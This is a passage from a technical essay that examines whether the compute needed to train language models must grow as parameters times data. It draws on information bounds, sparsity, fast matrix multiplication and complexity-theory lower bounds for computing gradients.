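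The estimates for Chinchilla, 1.2 to 1.8 bits per parameter, are below both capacities, though not far below the smaller one. This agreement is only suggestive, because the capacity experiments measure memorised details, while the area under the loss curve mostly reflects patterns that help with new text. The estimate also exceeds both capacities when the model is trained on more data. At 210 tokens per parameter, the median for large dense models today, the formula implies that a 70-billion-parameter model absorbs 5.5 bits per parameter with the refitted constants and 10 with the published ones. These estimates must be too high, unless such models can hold more than either experiment suggests.

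The capacity figures also change the result of one of Ord's checks. He assumes GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters of roughly 30 bits each and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. He is surprised that this matches the 3 bits of information a token offers, and guesses that inefficient learning and inefficient storage roughly cancel out. But a parameter's size on disk is a poor guide to how much information it can hold. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, the same model could hold only 0.2 to 0.36 bits per token. Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits and that a model may fall well short of them.

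### The counting bound

Suppose training has to fill N parameters with b bits each, and each example supplies at most k bits. The parameters then hold bN bits in total, so training needs at least

bN/k examples.

If b and k stay constant as models grow, the data must grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters. This would be a third reason for proportional growth, besides overparameterisation and the Chinchilla experiments. Unlike those two, it would apply to any training method.

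For language models, the bound is weak. With b = 2 and k = 3, it requires two thirds of a token per parameter, or 47 billion tokens for a model of Chinchilla's size. Chinchilla used 30 times as many. Closing the gap by setting k to 0.09 is circular, because the 0.09 bits per token and the 1.8 bits per parameter come from the same total, so dividing one by the other gives back the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind chose. To prove that a model needs 20, someone would have to show that no method can absorb more than about a tenth of a bit from a token.

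The bound also assumes that all the information in the parameters comes from the examples. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The rules take up very little space, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about how to play well. AlphaZero acquired that information through computation. Anyone with unlimited computing power could derive it from the rules, but a real player could not.

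b need not stay constant. If the model and the dataset both grow tenfold, the published constants imply that the bits absorbed per parameter fall by nearly half, and the refitted constants imply a larger drop.

### A theorem about the best division

Jeon and Van Roy have proved something close to the Chinchilla result for a much simpler kind of network. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), they assume that an infinitely wide network with a single hidden layer and d inputs generates yes-or-no labels. The learner has to approximate it with a network of the same type that has only n hidden units, and thus p = dn parameters. After T examples, the learner's error above the irreducible minimum is at most about

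dKℓ/(2T) + 3K/n,

where K measures how complicated the infinite network is and ℓ stands for factors that grow only logarithmically. The first term is the error from seeing too few examples, and the second is the error from using too small a network. If the compute budget is C = pT, the sum is lowest when the two terms are equal, which happens at T = (ℓ/6)p. Apart from the logarithms, then, the best number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and both grow as the square root of compute.

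The result describes the lowest point of an upper bound on the error. Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the bound is close to the true error, but have not proved it. In an earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), they trained such networks by gradient descent on up to about 150,000 examples. As the compute budget grew, the measured relation between the best network size and the best amount of data became statistically indistinguishable from proportional.

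In this theorem, data and model size grow together because both error terms shrink at the same rate. One halves when the model size doubles, and the other halves when the data doubles. The reason is not that every new parameter needs a fixed amount of new information. The information needed to specify the smaller network grows only with the logarithm of its width, so each added parameter adds less information than the one before. In the notation of the Chinchilla law, α and β are both 1. Halving the reducible error would then take only 4 times the compute, compared with 49 times under the refitted law for text, so language is much harder to learn than the data in the theorem.

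The theorem assumes that training compute is parameters times data, so it can't show whether it has to be. It also assumes that the learner draws perfect conclusions from its examples, and doesn't count the work this takes. If compute were p + T instead, the same bound would be lowest at T = p√(ℓ/6). The data would still grow in proportion to the model, but total compute would grow only linearly with model size. Quadratic growth therefore requires both that data should grow with the model and that each example takes work proportional to the number of parameters. Jeon and Van Roy give a reason only for the first.

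### Networks that can grow without more data

The counting bound applies to parameters whose individual values the data must determine, and not every parameter has to be determined this way. Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, disputes the old statistical rule that a model needs at least as many examples as parameters. His simplest counterexample is a chain of L layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single number, so the output is the input times the product of all L numbers. One example, say an input of 2 with an output of 6, is enough to show that the product is 3, even if the chain has a million parameters.

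The same is true of wider networks. If each of L layers has n units and multiplies its input by an n × n matrix, the network has Ln² parameters, but together the layers multiply by a single n × n matrix, which n suitable examples determine. Baldi gives similar constructions for networks of logical functions and of units that switch on above a threshold. In each case he can add layers indefinitely without needing more examples.

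Baldi's explanation is that many parameter settings produce exactly the same behaviour. The data have to identify the right group of equivalent settings, but not which member of the group training reaches. The number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups, which can be far smaller than bN. Baldi applies this to a popular argument about the brain, which has about 10¹⁵ synapses but lives for only about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Even at 1,000 examples per second, a lifetime provides far fewer examples than the brain has synapses. Some people conclude that the genes must fix most synapses in advance, or that the brain learns in some special way. Baldi argues that either may be true, but that the count supports neither.

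The constructions refute the general rule, but they have little bearing on how much data a language model needs. In the linear chains and tables, the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute, so a developer would have no reason to include them. Larger language models predict text better, so at least some of their additional parameters are useful. How many bits those parameters need is an empirical question that the storage experiments do not settle, because they measure how much a network can hold.

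### Bits and work

The counting bound sets a minimum number of examples a learner needs, but no comparable minimum on the work each example requires. By the published constants, Chinchilla processed about 11 tokens for every bit it absorbed, and it used all 70 billion parameters on each token. Copying a text file onto a disk stores every bit of the file, and the work per token does not depend on the size of the disk. A copied file cannot make predictions, but the example shows that taking in information does not by itself require work proportional to the size of the memory.

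Data that contains little information can still take a lot of compute to learn. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict four steps of the chaotic automaton on a row of 32 cells, but hid up to five of the starting cells. The rule that generated the data was equally short in every case, but the compute needed for the loss to settle grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to try every possible combination of their values.

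## The argument that training need not be quadratic

If one token can teach a model at most a few bits, it seems wasteful to use all N parameters to absorb it. The argument for much cheaper training has four premises:

1. A data point teaches a model only a few bits.
2. Changing a few parameters is enough to store a few bits.
3. A learner can find the parameters to change without examining all of them.
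4. It can also make the prediction that reveals its error without using all of them.

If all four hold, the work per token would barely have to grow with model size. The learner still has to find the right parameters, but log₂N yes-or-no questions are enough to find one item among N. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, that is 36 questions. At 36 steps per token, training on its 1.4 trillion tokens would take about 5 × 10¹³ steps. The actual run used about 12 billion times as many FLOP. If data grows in proportion to model size, the total computation would grow as N log N instead of N².

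The argument does not seem to have a standard published version, though parts of it appear in writing about AI forecasts. A commenter in the forum thread *on ai scaling* proposed using the number of bits by which a model's loss per token can fall to estimate how many tokens it takes to specify the model's parameters. Forecasters more often assume that training compute grows with parameters times data. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) multiplies the compute needed to run the model once by the number of data points, and adds only that better algorithms could reduce training compute significantly over the following decades.

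### A table of counts

Before neural networks became standard, many language models were tables of counts. For every pair of consecutive words in the training text, the table recorded which words came next and how often. If "the capital" appears 1,000 times and "of" follows it 600 times, the model gives "of" a probability of 0.6 after "the capital".

This learner satisfies all four premises. To train on one word, it adds 1 to two numbers, the count for that word after that pair and the total for the pair. To predict, it reads the same entries. It finds the right entry with a hash function, a short fixed calculation that turns words into a memory address, so each word takes about the same amount of computation with a thousand counts as with a trillion. The address may be 36 bits long, which is far more information than the learner gets from one word, but the learner computes the address from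 the words it is given and doesn't have to learn it.

Training compute therefore grows only with the data size D, no matter how many counts the table holds, so no general law of learning requires every learner's compute to grow with parameters times data.

The table's entries are independent of one another, so it cannot apply what it records about one sequence to a similar one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, about 90 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data, and 3 × 10²³ five-word sequences. Most long sequences in a new text will not have appeared in the training text, so the table gives them a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Practical versions avoid the zeros by using the counts for shorter sequences, which takes a few more lookups, but the entries for similar words remain separate. If the training text mentions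 many vets examining cats, the counts for "kitten" do not change. A neural network represents words as lists of numbers, and words with similar uses end up with similar lists. An example about a cat therefore also changes what the network predicts about kittens, because both predictions depend on many of the same parameters. This sharing is also the main reason to doubt that a few parameters per token are enough.

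### Free training, expensive prediction

Training takes even less compute in nearest-neighbour search, because the learner just stores every example with its answer. To make a prediction, it finds the stored example most similar to the new case and copies that example's answer.

Suppose a system stores each of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training positions as a list of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a new context with all of them to predict one token takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 20,000 times as much as a forward pass through Chinchilla. An index that groups similar examples can skip most of these comparisons, though it may miss the closest match.

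The learner also needs a measure of similarity. Shared words are not enough, since "the vet examined the cat" and "the cat examined the vet" contain the same words but mean different things. Much of what a language model learns is which earlier contexts are relevant to a new one. Nearest-neighbour search has to get this from somewhere else, in practice often from an already trained neural network.

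It is thus easy to train a learner with little compute if its predictions can be inaccurate or take a lot of compute. The claim that training could take N log N compute is interesting only for a learner that predicts about as well as a transformer and takes no more compute to run.

### What a few bits can change

The number of bits per data point is also small outside text. *Learning, fast and slow* (2022) estimates that animals and people often learn about 1 bit from each rewarded or corrected experience. A cat in a puzzle box may try several hundred actions before one opens the door, so it must learn about 8 bits to identify the right one. Cats master such boxes after 5 to 20 successes, which is roughly 1 bit per success. A child who learns to point to the kangaroo in an alphabet book with one animal per letter gains log₂26, or 4.7 bits.

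A model can absorb far less information per token in reinforcement learning, where it attempts a task and learns from whether it succeeded. Ord estimates that a long task may give a model less than 1 bit for a million tokens of its own output. Processing those tokens forwards and backwards would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for a dense model of Chinchilla's size, compared with estimates of 5 to 7 × 10¹² FLOP per absorbed bit in Chinchilla's ordinary training.

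A small amount of information can have many consequences. Learning which of a thousand cities a colleague has moved to takes about 10 bits, but it changes what to expect about her working hours, language, rent and local weather. The number of bits does not include the work of drawing these conclusions. A learner could store the city in one place and draw the conclusions only when someone asks, which moves the work from training to prediction, as nearest-neighbour search does. This may save a lot of computation overall, because most facts rarely matter. But a model that has to answer in a single quick pass cannot postpone all of this work.

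Another difficulty is that which few bits of an example are useful may depend on what the other examples contain. In *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager (2016) studied what algorithms can learn if they extract only a few bits from each example, and obtained upper and lower bounds on the number of examples they need. If the learner needs many more examples when it takes less from each, D rises and some of the saving disappears. But the upper bounds mean that for some tasks the increase in D is tolerable.

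The forum post *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* is more pessimistic. It predicts mathematical limits on the speed of learning, because a system has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing earlier knowledge. The child with the animal book can skip steps because she already recognises pictures, words and most of the animals. But needing a minimum number of successive steps does not set a minimum amount of work for each step. Training with N log N computation would still read every token in order.

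### One bit and a million coefficients

Linear regression shows why storing a bit in a few parameters can be a bad idea. Suppose an output is the weighted sum of a million inputs, each either +1 or −1, plus random noise. The learner has to find the million weights from examples.

If the learner's uncertainty and the noise both follow the usual bell curve, one example supplies

½ log₂(1 + S) bits,

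where S is the variance of the learner's uncertainty about the output, divided by the variance of the noise. When S is 3, the example supplies exactly 1 bit. That bit concerns the sum of all the coefficients, each with the sign of its input, and no coefficient in particular. If the learner starts out equally unsure of every coefficient, its best response is to move all million of them by the same tiny amount, up or down depending on the input's sign.

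The learner could instead put the whole correction into a few coefficients. Suppose the prediction on this example needs to rise by δ. Changing k coefficients by δ/k each achieves this. On another example, with a different random pattern of signs, the k changes partly cancel and typically shift the prediction by δ/√k. Changing all million coefficients therefore disturbs other predictions by about a thousandth of δ, while changing 100 disturbs them by about a tenth of δ, and changing only one moves every other prediction by the full δ. Nearly all of that movement is damage, because the original error came from small errors in a million coefficients.

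Neuroscientists call this problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) describe it as the question of how a network can learn one item without affecting a second when both use the same synapses, the connections between neurons. The slides also list resistance to noise and the ability to generalise as strengths of distributed networks, so sharing synapses is worthwhile despite the interference.

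It also means that learning takes many updates. Van Rossum (2023), who studies the energy that brains use to form memories, reports that a network appears to need at least 100 million synaptic updates to reach 95% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Blier and Ollivier estimated that a network absorbs at most 4,100 bits from the MNIST labels. Together these figures suggest more than 24,000 updates per bit, though the comparison is loose because Blier and Ollivier used a different, more accurate network.

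The best reply is that the amount of computation depends on how the inputs represent the world. If only 100 of the million inputs are nonzero in each example, the prediction needs only 100 coefficients, and gradient descent changes only those 100. The table of counts is the extreme case, since only one entry is active at a time. Two examples that each activate 100 inputs at random share 0.01 active inputs on average, so learning from one almost never interferes with predictions about the other, but it almost never improves them either. A representation of language would have to be sparse enough to keep the computation small, yet similar situations would have to share enough active inputs for learning about one to improve predictions about another. The regression example doesn't rule out such a representation, but it doesn't show how to find one.

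### Finding the parameters to change

Finding a parameter can take far more steps than there are bits in its address. A reader can find one name among a million in an alphabetical directory with about 20 comparisons, because each comparison excludes half of the remaining names. But to find out whose telephone number ends in 4471, the reader has to check the entries one by one. Finding one of Chinchilla's parameters with 36 questions would require something like alphabetical order, so that a quick test could rule out half of the remaining candidates each time. No such order is known for an ordinary trained network.

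Backpropagation is efficient, but it still computes the slope for every parameter, including those that turn out to hardly matter.

Van Rossum proposes two ways to save energy by changing fewer synapses. The first is to change only the synapses that would receive large updates. A computer would normally have to calculate all the updates to find the large ones, so this method reduces the number of changes but saves very little arithmetic. It could still benefit a brain if changing synapses is what uses the energy. The second is to allow changes only in a subset of synapses that form a path through the network. A learner can choose such a path in advance, without calculating all the updates, but then it can't pick the best synapses for each example.

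Neither method reduces the arithmetic in the forward pass, which is a third of the total. Even if finding and changing the right parameters took no computation, training a dense network would still take 2ND operations.

### Predicting with part of the network

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that a model can predict a token without using all its parameters. This seems plausible at first, because predicting that "of" follows "the capital" takes no knowledge of chemistry, yet a dense model still uses whatever parameters store information about chemistry. If a prediction uses only m parameters, the slopes for the others are zero, so the backward pass can skip them too. Training then takes about 6mD operations, plus the operations needed to choose the m parameters.

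How fast m grows with N matters more than how small it is. If a model always uses a tenth of its parameters, training takes 0.6ND operations instead of 6ND, but this is still quadratic when data grows with the model. To reach roughly N log N, m has to stay almost constant while N grows a thousandfold.

Trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. The blog post *Do We Really Need Model Compression?* (2020) lists several kinds: many weights are close to zero, large tables of weights can be replaced by products of smaller ones, a few bits per weight are often enough, and different layers tend to learn similar functions. But this redundancy shows up after training, and most of it is the same for every input. For example, removing the near-zero weights gives a smaller network that still uses all its remaining weights on each token.

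The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* distinguishes three easily confused ideas. With weight sparsity, most weights are zero. With circuit sparsity, most of the features a network detects are not connected to one another. With activation sparsity, each feature is active only occasionally. Reducing the computation needed for prediction in a large model depends mainly on activation sparsity, because the model can then contain many parameters that matter only for some tokens. This saves computation only if the computer can identify the inactive features without first calculating them.

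Making that choice need not take much arithmetic. Suppose the model makes 36 decisions in a row, each by comparing its current state, a list of 8,192 numbers, with one stored list. This takes about 600,000 FLOP, compared with 140 billion for a forward pass through Chinchilla. Learning to make the decisions well is harder. When the model uses one group of parameters, the slopes don't show whether another group would have predicted better. The model can try a second group now and then, but the 36 decisions have 70 billion possible outcomes, and it can try only a tiny fraction of them on any token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, show that such choices can be learned, at least when the number of options is modest.

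Grammar, topic and tone affect most words in a passage, so the parameters that handle them must be used for almost every token. If this shared set of parameters stays small as models grow, and the additional parameters mostly hold facts that rarely come up, m can grow slowly. But if better prediction depends mainly on a larger shared set, the compute per token will keep rising with N. The four premises do not settle which is true.

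Training can also use fewer FLOP per token without choosing among parameters. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* argues that a change confined to training can substantially increase the number of tokens processed with the same FLOP, while the finished model keeps its ordinary architecture. So producing a dense model need not take 6N FLOP per token. But a method that processed ten tokens with the FLOP normally used for one would still take 0.6ND FLOP, which grows with model size times data size.

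### Sharing work between examples

The four premises would be enough to make training subquadratic, but some of them may not be necessary. Each concerns a single example, and a learner that processes many examples together can sometimes save computation even if every example affects every parameter.

Suppose the earlier regression problem has N coefficients and N examples, and its +1s and −1s form a Hadamard matrix, a regular pattern in which any two examples agree on exactly half of their inputs. Every output depends on every coefficient. Working through the examples one at a time takes about N² operations. A faster method adds and subtracts the outputs in pairs, then does the same to the results, for log₂N rounds in total. Dividing the final results by N gives exactly the coefficients that fit the data best. With 2²⁰ coefficients, about a million, this takes 21 million additions and subtractions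 instead of 1.1 trillion, because many coefficients share partial sums.

*On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* considers a similar shortcut for neural networks. The standard method takes about nm log n steps to compute the full gradient for a network with one hidden layer of n units, given m examples with very few inputs each. The paper notes that no earlier result ruled out an algorithm that does this in about (n + m) log n steps. Its own conditional proofs are evidence against such a shortcut once the examples have somewhat more inputs.

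The example refutes the common inference that the work has to be N times D because every token affects every parameter. It is weak evidence that anyone could train a language model this way, since sentences do not come in a Hadamard pattern and a transformer is far from linear.

### The size of the gap

Chinchilla's training took 400 billion times the minimum of N + D steps, and this gap gets wider as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is

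6ND/(N + D) = 120N²/21N ≈ 5.7N.

In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Filan and Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, consider a larger case in which a developer trains on 400 trillion tokens, roughly all the text on the indexed web. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 20 trillion parameters, and training would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The minimum for that run is 4.2 × 10¹⁴ steps, so the gap is a factor of about 110 trillion, nearly 300 times Chinchilla's.

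These ratios are very little evidence of waste, because they follow directly from the formula C ≈ 6ND. Since D is much larger than N, dividing 6ND by N + D gives about 6N, which is the number of FLOP a dense model uses on each token. Someone who believes that every one of those operations is necessary would calculate the same ratios.

A comparison with the brain gives a separate reason to expect room for improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, puts the learning of a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that a future model, GPT-6, would take 10²⁹. If an operation in the model were as useful as one in a brain, the model would be 10⁵ times less efficient. The note multiplies this by a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, because brains could have better training data and better algorithms. The midpoint is a total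 improvement of about 10¹². Its closeness to Chinchilla's gap of 4 × 10¹¹ is a coincidence, since the two figures measure different things. Most of the 10¹² comes from the assumed improvements on the brain, which nobody has observed.

The brain is not evidence that training compute can scale as N + D either. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* uses about 10¹⁴ synapses and 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 0.1 to 1,000 operations per synapse per second. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) gives a lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP. On these estimates too, the compute used for learning is a rate multiplied by a duration, and it could well grow with the number of synapses. The brain may get more out of each operation and still need compute proportional to the product of its size and its learning time.

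The minimum of N + D also leaves out the work of finding good parameters, but bounds that count only input and output are sometimes nearly achievable. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, much as training uses every parameter on every token. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, found one that takes about n^1.58 steps, and mathematicians have since reduced this to about n log n, only slightly more than the number of steps needed to read the digits.

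For other problems, the best known methods still take far more steps than reading the input and writing the answer. One example is recovering the 128-bit key of a standard cipher, given the cipher's name, a message and its encrypted version. Reading the input and writing the answer takes a few hundred steps, but for a well-designed cipher, the best known methods are hardly faster than trying all 3 × 10³⁸ keys. The known method for training also takes far more steps than reading the input and writing the output, but we can't tell from this gap whether training is more like multiplication or more like breaking a cipher.

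## What complexity theory says about cheaper training

Nobody can prove that there is no much faster way to train a neural network. But computer scientists can often show that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem that has resisted decades of effort. Backurs, Indyk and Schmidt did this for neural networks in *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization*. They concluded that computing the full gradient for n units and m examples probably can't be done in about n + m steps instead of n × m. This conclusion depends on a conjecture about logic puzzles.

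### A conjecture about logic puzzles

A satisfiability puzzle has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all the settings takes 2^v attempts. When no clause has more than three variables, the best algorithms take about 1.31^v steps, but their advantage over trying every setting shrinks as clauses get longer.

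The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that this advantage disappears as clauses get longer. If it is true, then for any base b below 2, such as 1.99, there is a clause length at which no algorithm can solve every puzzle in b^v steps. This is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which rules out only algorithms whose running time is a fixed power of the puzzle's size. The main evidence for the hypothesis is that 60 years of research have not produced a counterexample.

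The hypothesis has consequences for much easier problems. Suppose two teams have n people each, and everyone lists the languages they speak. The orthogonal-vectors problem is to decide whether some pair, one from each team, has no language in common. Each person's list is a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each language they speak, and two rows are orthogonal if they never both have a 1 in the same place. Comparing every member of one team with every member of the other takes n² comparisons. Faster algorithms exist for short rows, but their running time approaches n² as the rows get longer (Alman, Liang and colleagues, 2022, *Bypass Exponential Time Preprocessing*).

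A puzzle with 40 variables shows how the two problems are related. Splitting the variables into two groups of 20 gives each group 2²⁰ possible settings, about a million. Each setting gets a row with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each group, solve the puzzle exactly when no clause has a 1 in both rows, which means the rows are orthogonal. There are about a trillion pairs, one for each of the 2⁴⁰ full settings. With v variables, each group has n = 2^(v/2) rows, so an algorithm that found an orthogonal pair in n^1.9 steps instead of n² would solve the puzzle in about 2^(0.95v) steps, and the hypothesis would be false.

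### Turning the puzzle into a gradient

Backurs and colleagues build a network whose gradient shows whether two sets of 0/1 rows contain an orthogonal pair, with one row from each set. Each row in the first set becomes a training example, and each row in the second becomes a unit. A unit counts the positions where its row and the example both have a 1, and outputs max(0, 1 − 2s), where s is that count. The output is 1 if the rows are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. The network sums the units' outputs, each multiplied by a top-layer weight that starts at zero.

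The network therefore outputs 0 on every example. If every example is also labeled +1, the slope of the loss with respect to the output is the same for each example, and for one common loss function it is −1. The slope for a unit's top-layer weight is then minus the number of examples orthogonal to that unit. With the examples 110 and 011 and the units 001 and 101, only 110 and 001 are orthogonal, so the slopes are −1 and 0. Adding up the slopes takes n more steps, and the sum is zero only if there is no orthogonal pair.

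A fast way of computing this gradient would therefore solve the orthogonal-vectors problem fast, and satisfiability too. Their Theorem 10 concludes that, if the hypothesis is true, computing the gradient takes at least

(nm)^(1−o(1)) steps,

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows. This rules out (nm)^0.99, and so also n + m when n and m are similar, but it leaves room for small savings such as a logarithmic factor. The number of inputs has to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of n. Earlier lower bounds in optimisation mostly counted how often an algorithm has to request a piece of information, such as a gradient. Backurs and colleagues count all the work, and their result covers every possible algorithm for an ordinary computer.

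A similar result holds for training the top layer itself. When n and m are similar, any method needs nearly quadratic time to compute the lowest loss that any setting of the top layer can reach, if the answer must be correct to within a factor of 1 + 1/(4n). For a layer of a million units, that means an error of at most one part in four million, which is far more precision than training a language model requires.

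### What the theorem leaves open

The need for precision is also the main weakness of the gradient result. With a million units and a million examples, one orthogonal pair among the trillion changes a single slope of the average loss by one millionth. Stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small batches, estimates slopes with errors thousands of times larger and still works. Backurs and colleagues see this as an advantage of the method, since its modest accuracy lets it avoid their lower bound.

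Stochastic gradient descent avoids the bound but still takes 6ND operations. The theorem does not imply that a better approximate method would need as many.

The theorem also concerns the hardest cases. The reduction converts the worst satisfiability puzzles into datasets and networks that no developer is likely to meet. Backurs and colleagues say that faster algorithms may exist for well-behaved data, such as data that varies in only a few directions. People have invented many such shortcuts for kernel methods, an older family of techniques that compare examples in pairs, and the lower bounds help explain why none of them works every time. Text has a great deal of structure, and a worst-case theorem can't settle whether a typical gradient on text is hard to compute.

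A small change in assumptions can decide whether a shortcut exists. *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of attention that compares tokens in threes instead of pairs. Computing it directly takes about n³ steps for n tokens, so a context of 256 tokens takes as many steps as 4,096 tokens of ordinary attention. The paper gives a way to approximate the gradient in nearly linear time as long as the numbers entering the comparisons stay below a certain size. If the limit is slightly looser, the same hypothesis implies that no algorithm does substantially better than n³. Others had already found nearly linear methods for ordinary attention under similar conditions. However, faster attention would not reduce the 6ND, which doesn't count these comparisons.

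Another limitation is that the theorem's lower bound multiplies examples by units, not by parameters, so for the networks developers actually train, it is little more than the time needed to read the data. A layer with d inputs and n units has nd parameters, so the usual method takes about ndm steps on m examples, while the bound is only nm. In many transformer layers, n is about the same as d, so the bound is about dm, which is the time it takes just to read the examples. In the wider layers, which typically have four times as many units as inputs, the bound is only four times that.

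### Multiplying matrices in fewer steps

This gap between units and parameters matters because a known method falls inside it. Running n examples through a layer with n inputs and n units amounts to multiplying two n × n matrices (tables of numbers). Done directly, this takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Because the entries can themselves be matrices, the same method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, and the number of multiplications then grows as n^2.81.

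Theorists have since lowered the exponent much further. *Training (Overparametrized) Neural Networks in Near-Linear Time* (van den Brand, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gave the best known value as just below 2.373. Alman, Duan and colleagues reduced it to about 2.3713 in a paper presented in 2025. Many computer scientists believe the true limit is 2, which would match the bound from Theorem 10.

The saving applies to a whole training run. A square layer has N = n² parameters. D tokens make D/n batches of n tokens, and each batch takes about n^2.37 steps, so the total is about D × n^1.37, or D × N^0.69. The backward pass consists of the same kind of multiplications.

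| Method | Steps for one batch | With n = 8,192, ignoring constants | Steps for D tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | n³ | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | D × N |
| Strassen | n^2.81 | 9.7 × 10¹⁰ | D × N^0.90 |
| Best known exponent | n^2.37 | 1.9 × 10⁹ | D × N^0.69 |
| Lower bound | n² | 6.7 × 10⁷ | D × N^0.5 |

In theory, the computation needed for training does not have to grow as N × D, even for a dense network that follows exactly the same steps of gradient descent. If data grows in proportion to model size, fast matrix multiplication takes about N^1.69 steps instead of N². This assumes that models grow by getting wider, because adding layers of the same width saves nothing extra. It also assumes that each batch has at least as many tokens as the layer has units, which is easily true for batches of half a million tokens.

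In practice, developers get almost none of this. The algorithms with exponents near 2.37 have such large constant factors that they would be slower than the direct method on any matrix a computer could store. Strassen's method is usable, and applying it wherever it helps reduces the total number of operations for 8,192 × 8,192 matrices by a factor of about three. But each level replaces one multiplication of blocks with many additions, which move a lot of data in and out of memory and so take up much of the time saved. Rounding errors also grow, which is a serious drawback when training uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. AI chips also have circuits built for direct multiplication and are comparatively slow at adding whole matrices.

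Chen, Medini and colleagues wrote in *SLIDE* (2019) that decades of work on faster matrix multiplication had brought minimal practical benefit. Progress since then has been slight. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. *TESSERA v2* (2026) still bases its operation count on the direct method.

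### Networks far wider than their data

Other theorists have proved that some networks can be trained quickly from start to finish. They studied extremely wide networks because these are easier to analyse. When a layer has vastly more units than there are examples, each parameter needs to change only slightly to fit the data. With such small changes, the network behaves almost like a linear formula, and theorists know a lot about fitting those.

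Van den Brand and colleagues used this to train a network with one hidden layer. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of passes through the data that grows as m² in the proofs, where m is again the number of examples. Their method also uses information about how the slopes themselves change, and it halves the error on every pass. This normally involves solving a huge system of equations each time. They make that affordable by multiplying the system by a random matrix, which compresses it, and using the small version to guide an approximate solution of the full one. For a network with n units and d inputs, the whole run takes about

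nmd + m³

steps, multiplied by logarithmic factors.

The "near-linear time" in the paper's title means near-linear in the size of a table with one slope for each pair of parameter and example, not in N + D. Since nd is the number of parameters, the first term is parameters times examples. The method trains the network in little more time than one ordinary pass through the data. That is much faster than making m² passes, but it does not make a single pass faster.

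The proof also requires a very wide network, with at least m⁴ units for m examples. A dataset of 1,000 examples therefore requires a trillion units, before counting another factor that depends on how similar the examples are. Van den Brand and colleagues attribute this width to current proof methods, not to the algorithm. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) partly supports this view. It proves that ordinary gradient methods converge quickly with a width roughly proportional to the number of examples, provided that each example has enough inputs and the units respond smoothly. It leaves open whether this is true of ReLU units, the common type that outputs zero below a threshold.

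Van den Brand and colleagues also argue that such techniques would do little to speed up training of deeper networks, because running the data through the network already takes time proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. But they consider each example separately, so they don't account for the time that fast matrix multiplication could save across a batch.

### Finding the units that fire

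Other results reduce the work in each pass by computing only the units that respond to an example. With ordinary ReLU units and random starting weights, about half respond to a given example, so skipping the others can at most halve the work. In *Does Preprocessing Help Training Over-parameterized Neural Networks?*, Song, Yang and Zhang (2021) raised the threshold for responding as the network gets wider, and showed that only about n^0.8 of the n units then respond. In a layer of a million units, that is at most a few times 63,000. The fraction that responds keeps falling as the layer grows, as it would have to for the work of training to grow more slowly than model size times data size.

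The algorithm still has to find the units that fire without checking all of them. Song and colleagues treat each unit's weights as a point in space. Each example defines a flat boundary, and the units that fire are the points on one side of it. Geometers have data structures for listing such points quickly, but these work badly when the space has many dimensions. With n units, m examples and d inputs per example, one of the algorithms takes about n^(1−1/d) × md steps per pass. Checking every unit would take about n^(1/d) times as many. For the MNIST images, which have 784 inputs each, and a layer of a trillion units, n^(1/d) is only 1.04, so the saving is less than 4%. Another algorithm takes about n^0.8 × md steps per pass, but according to Alman and colleagues it first needs about m^d steps to organise the data, a number with more than 3,700 digits for the MNIST training set.

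Alman and colleagues removed this obstacle with a much simpler structure, a binary tree for each example. The units' responses are at the bottom, and each position higher up holds the larger of the two values below it. To find the units that fire, the algorithm starts at the top and goes down only through positions with values above the threshold, so it skips whole branches of units that don't fire. Building the trees takes about as long as one ordinary pass.

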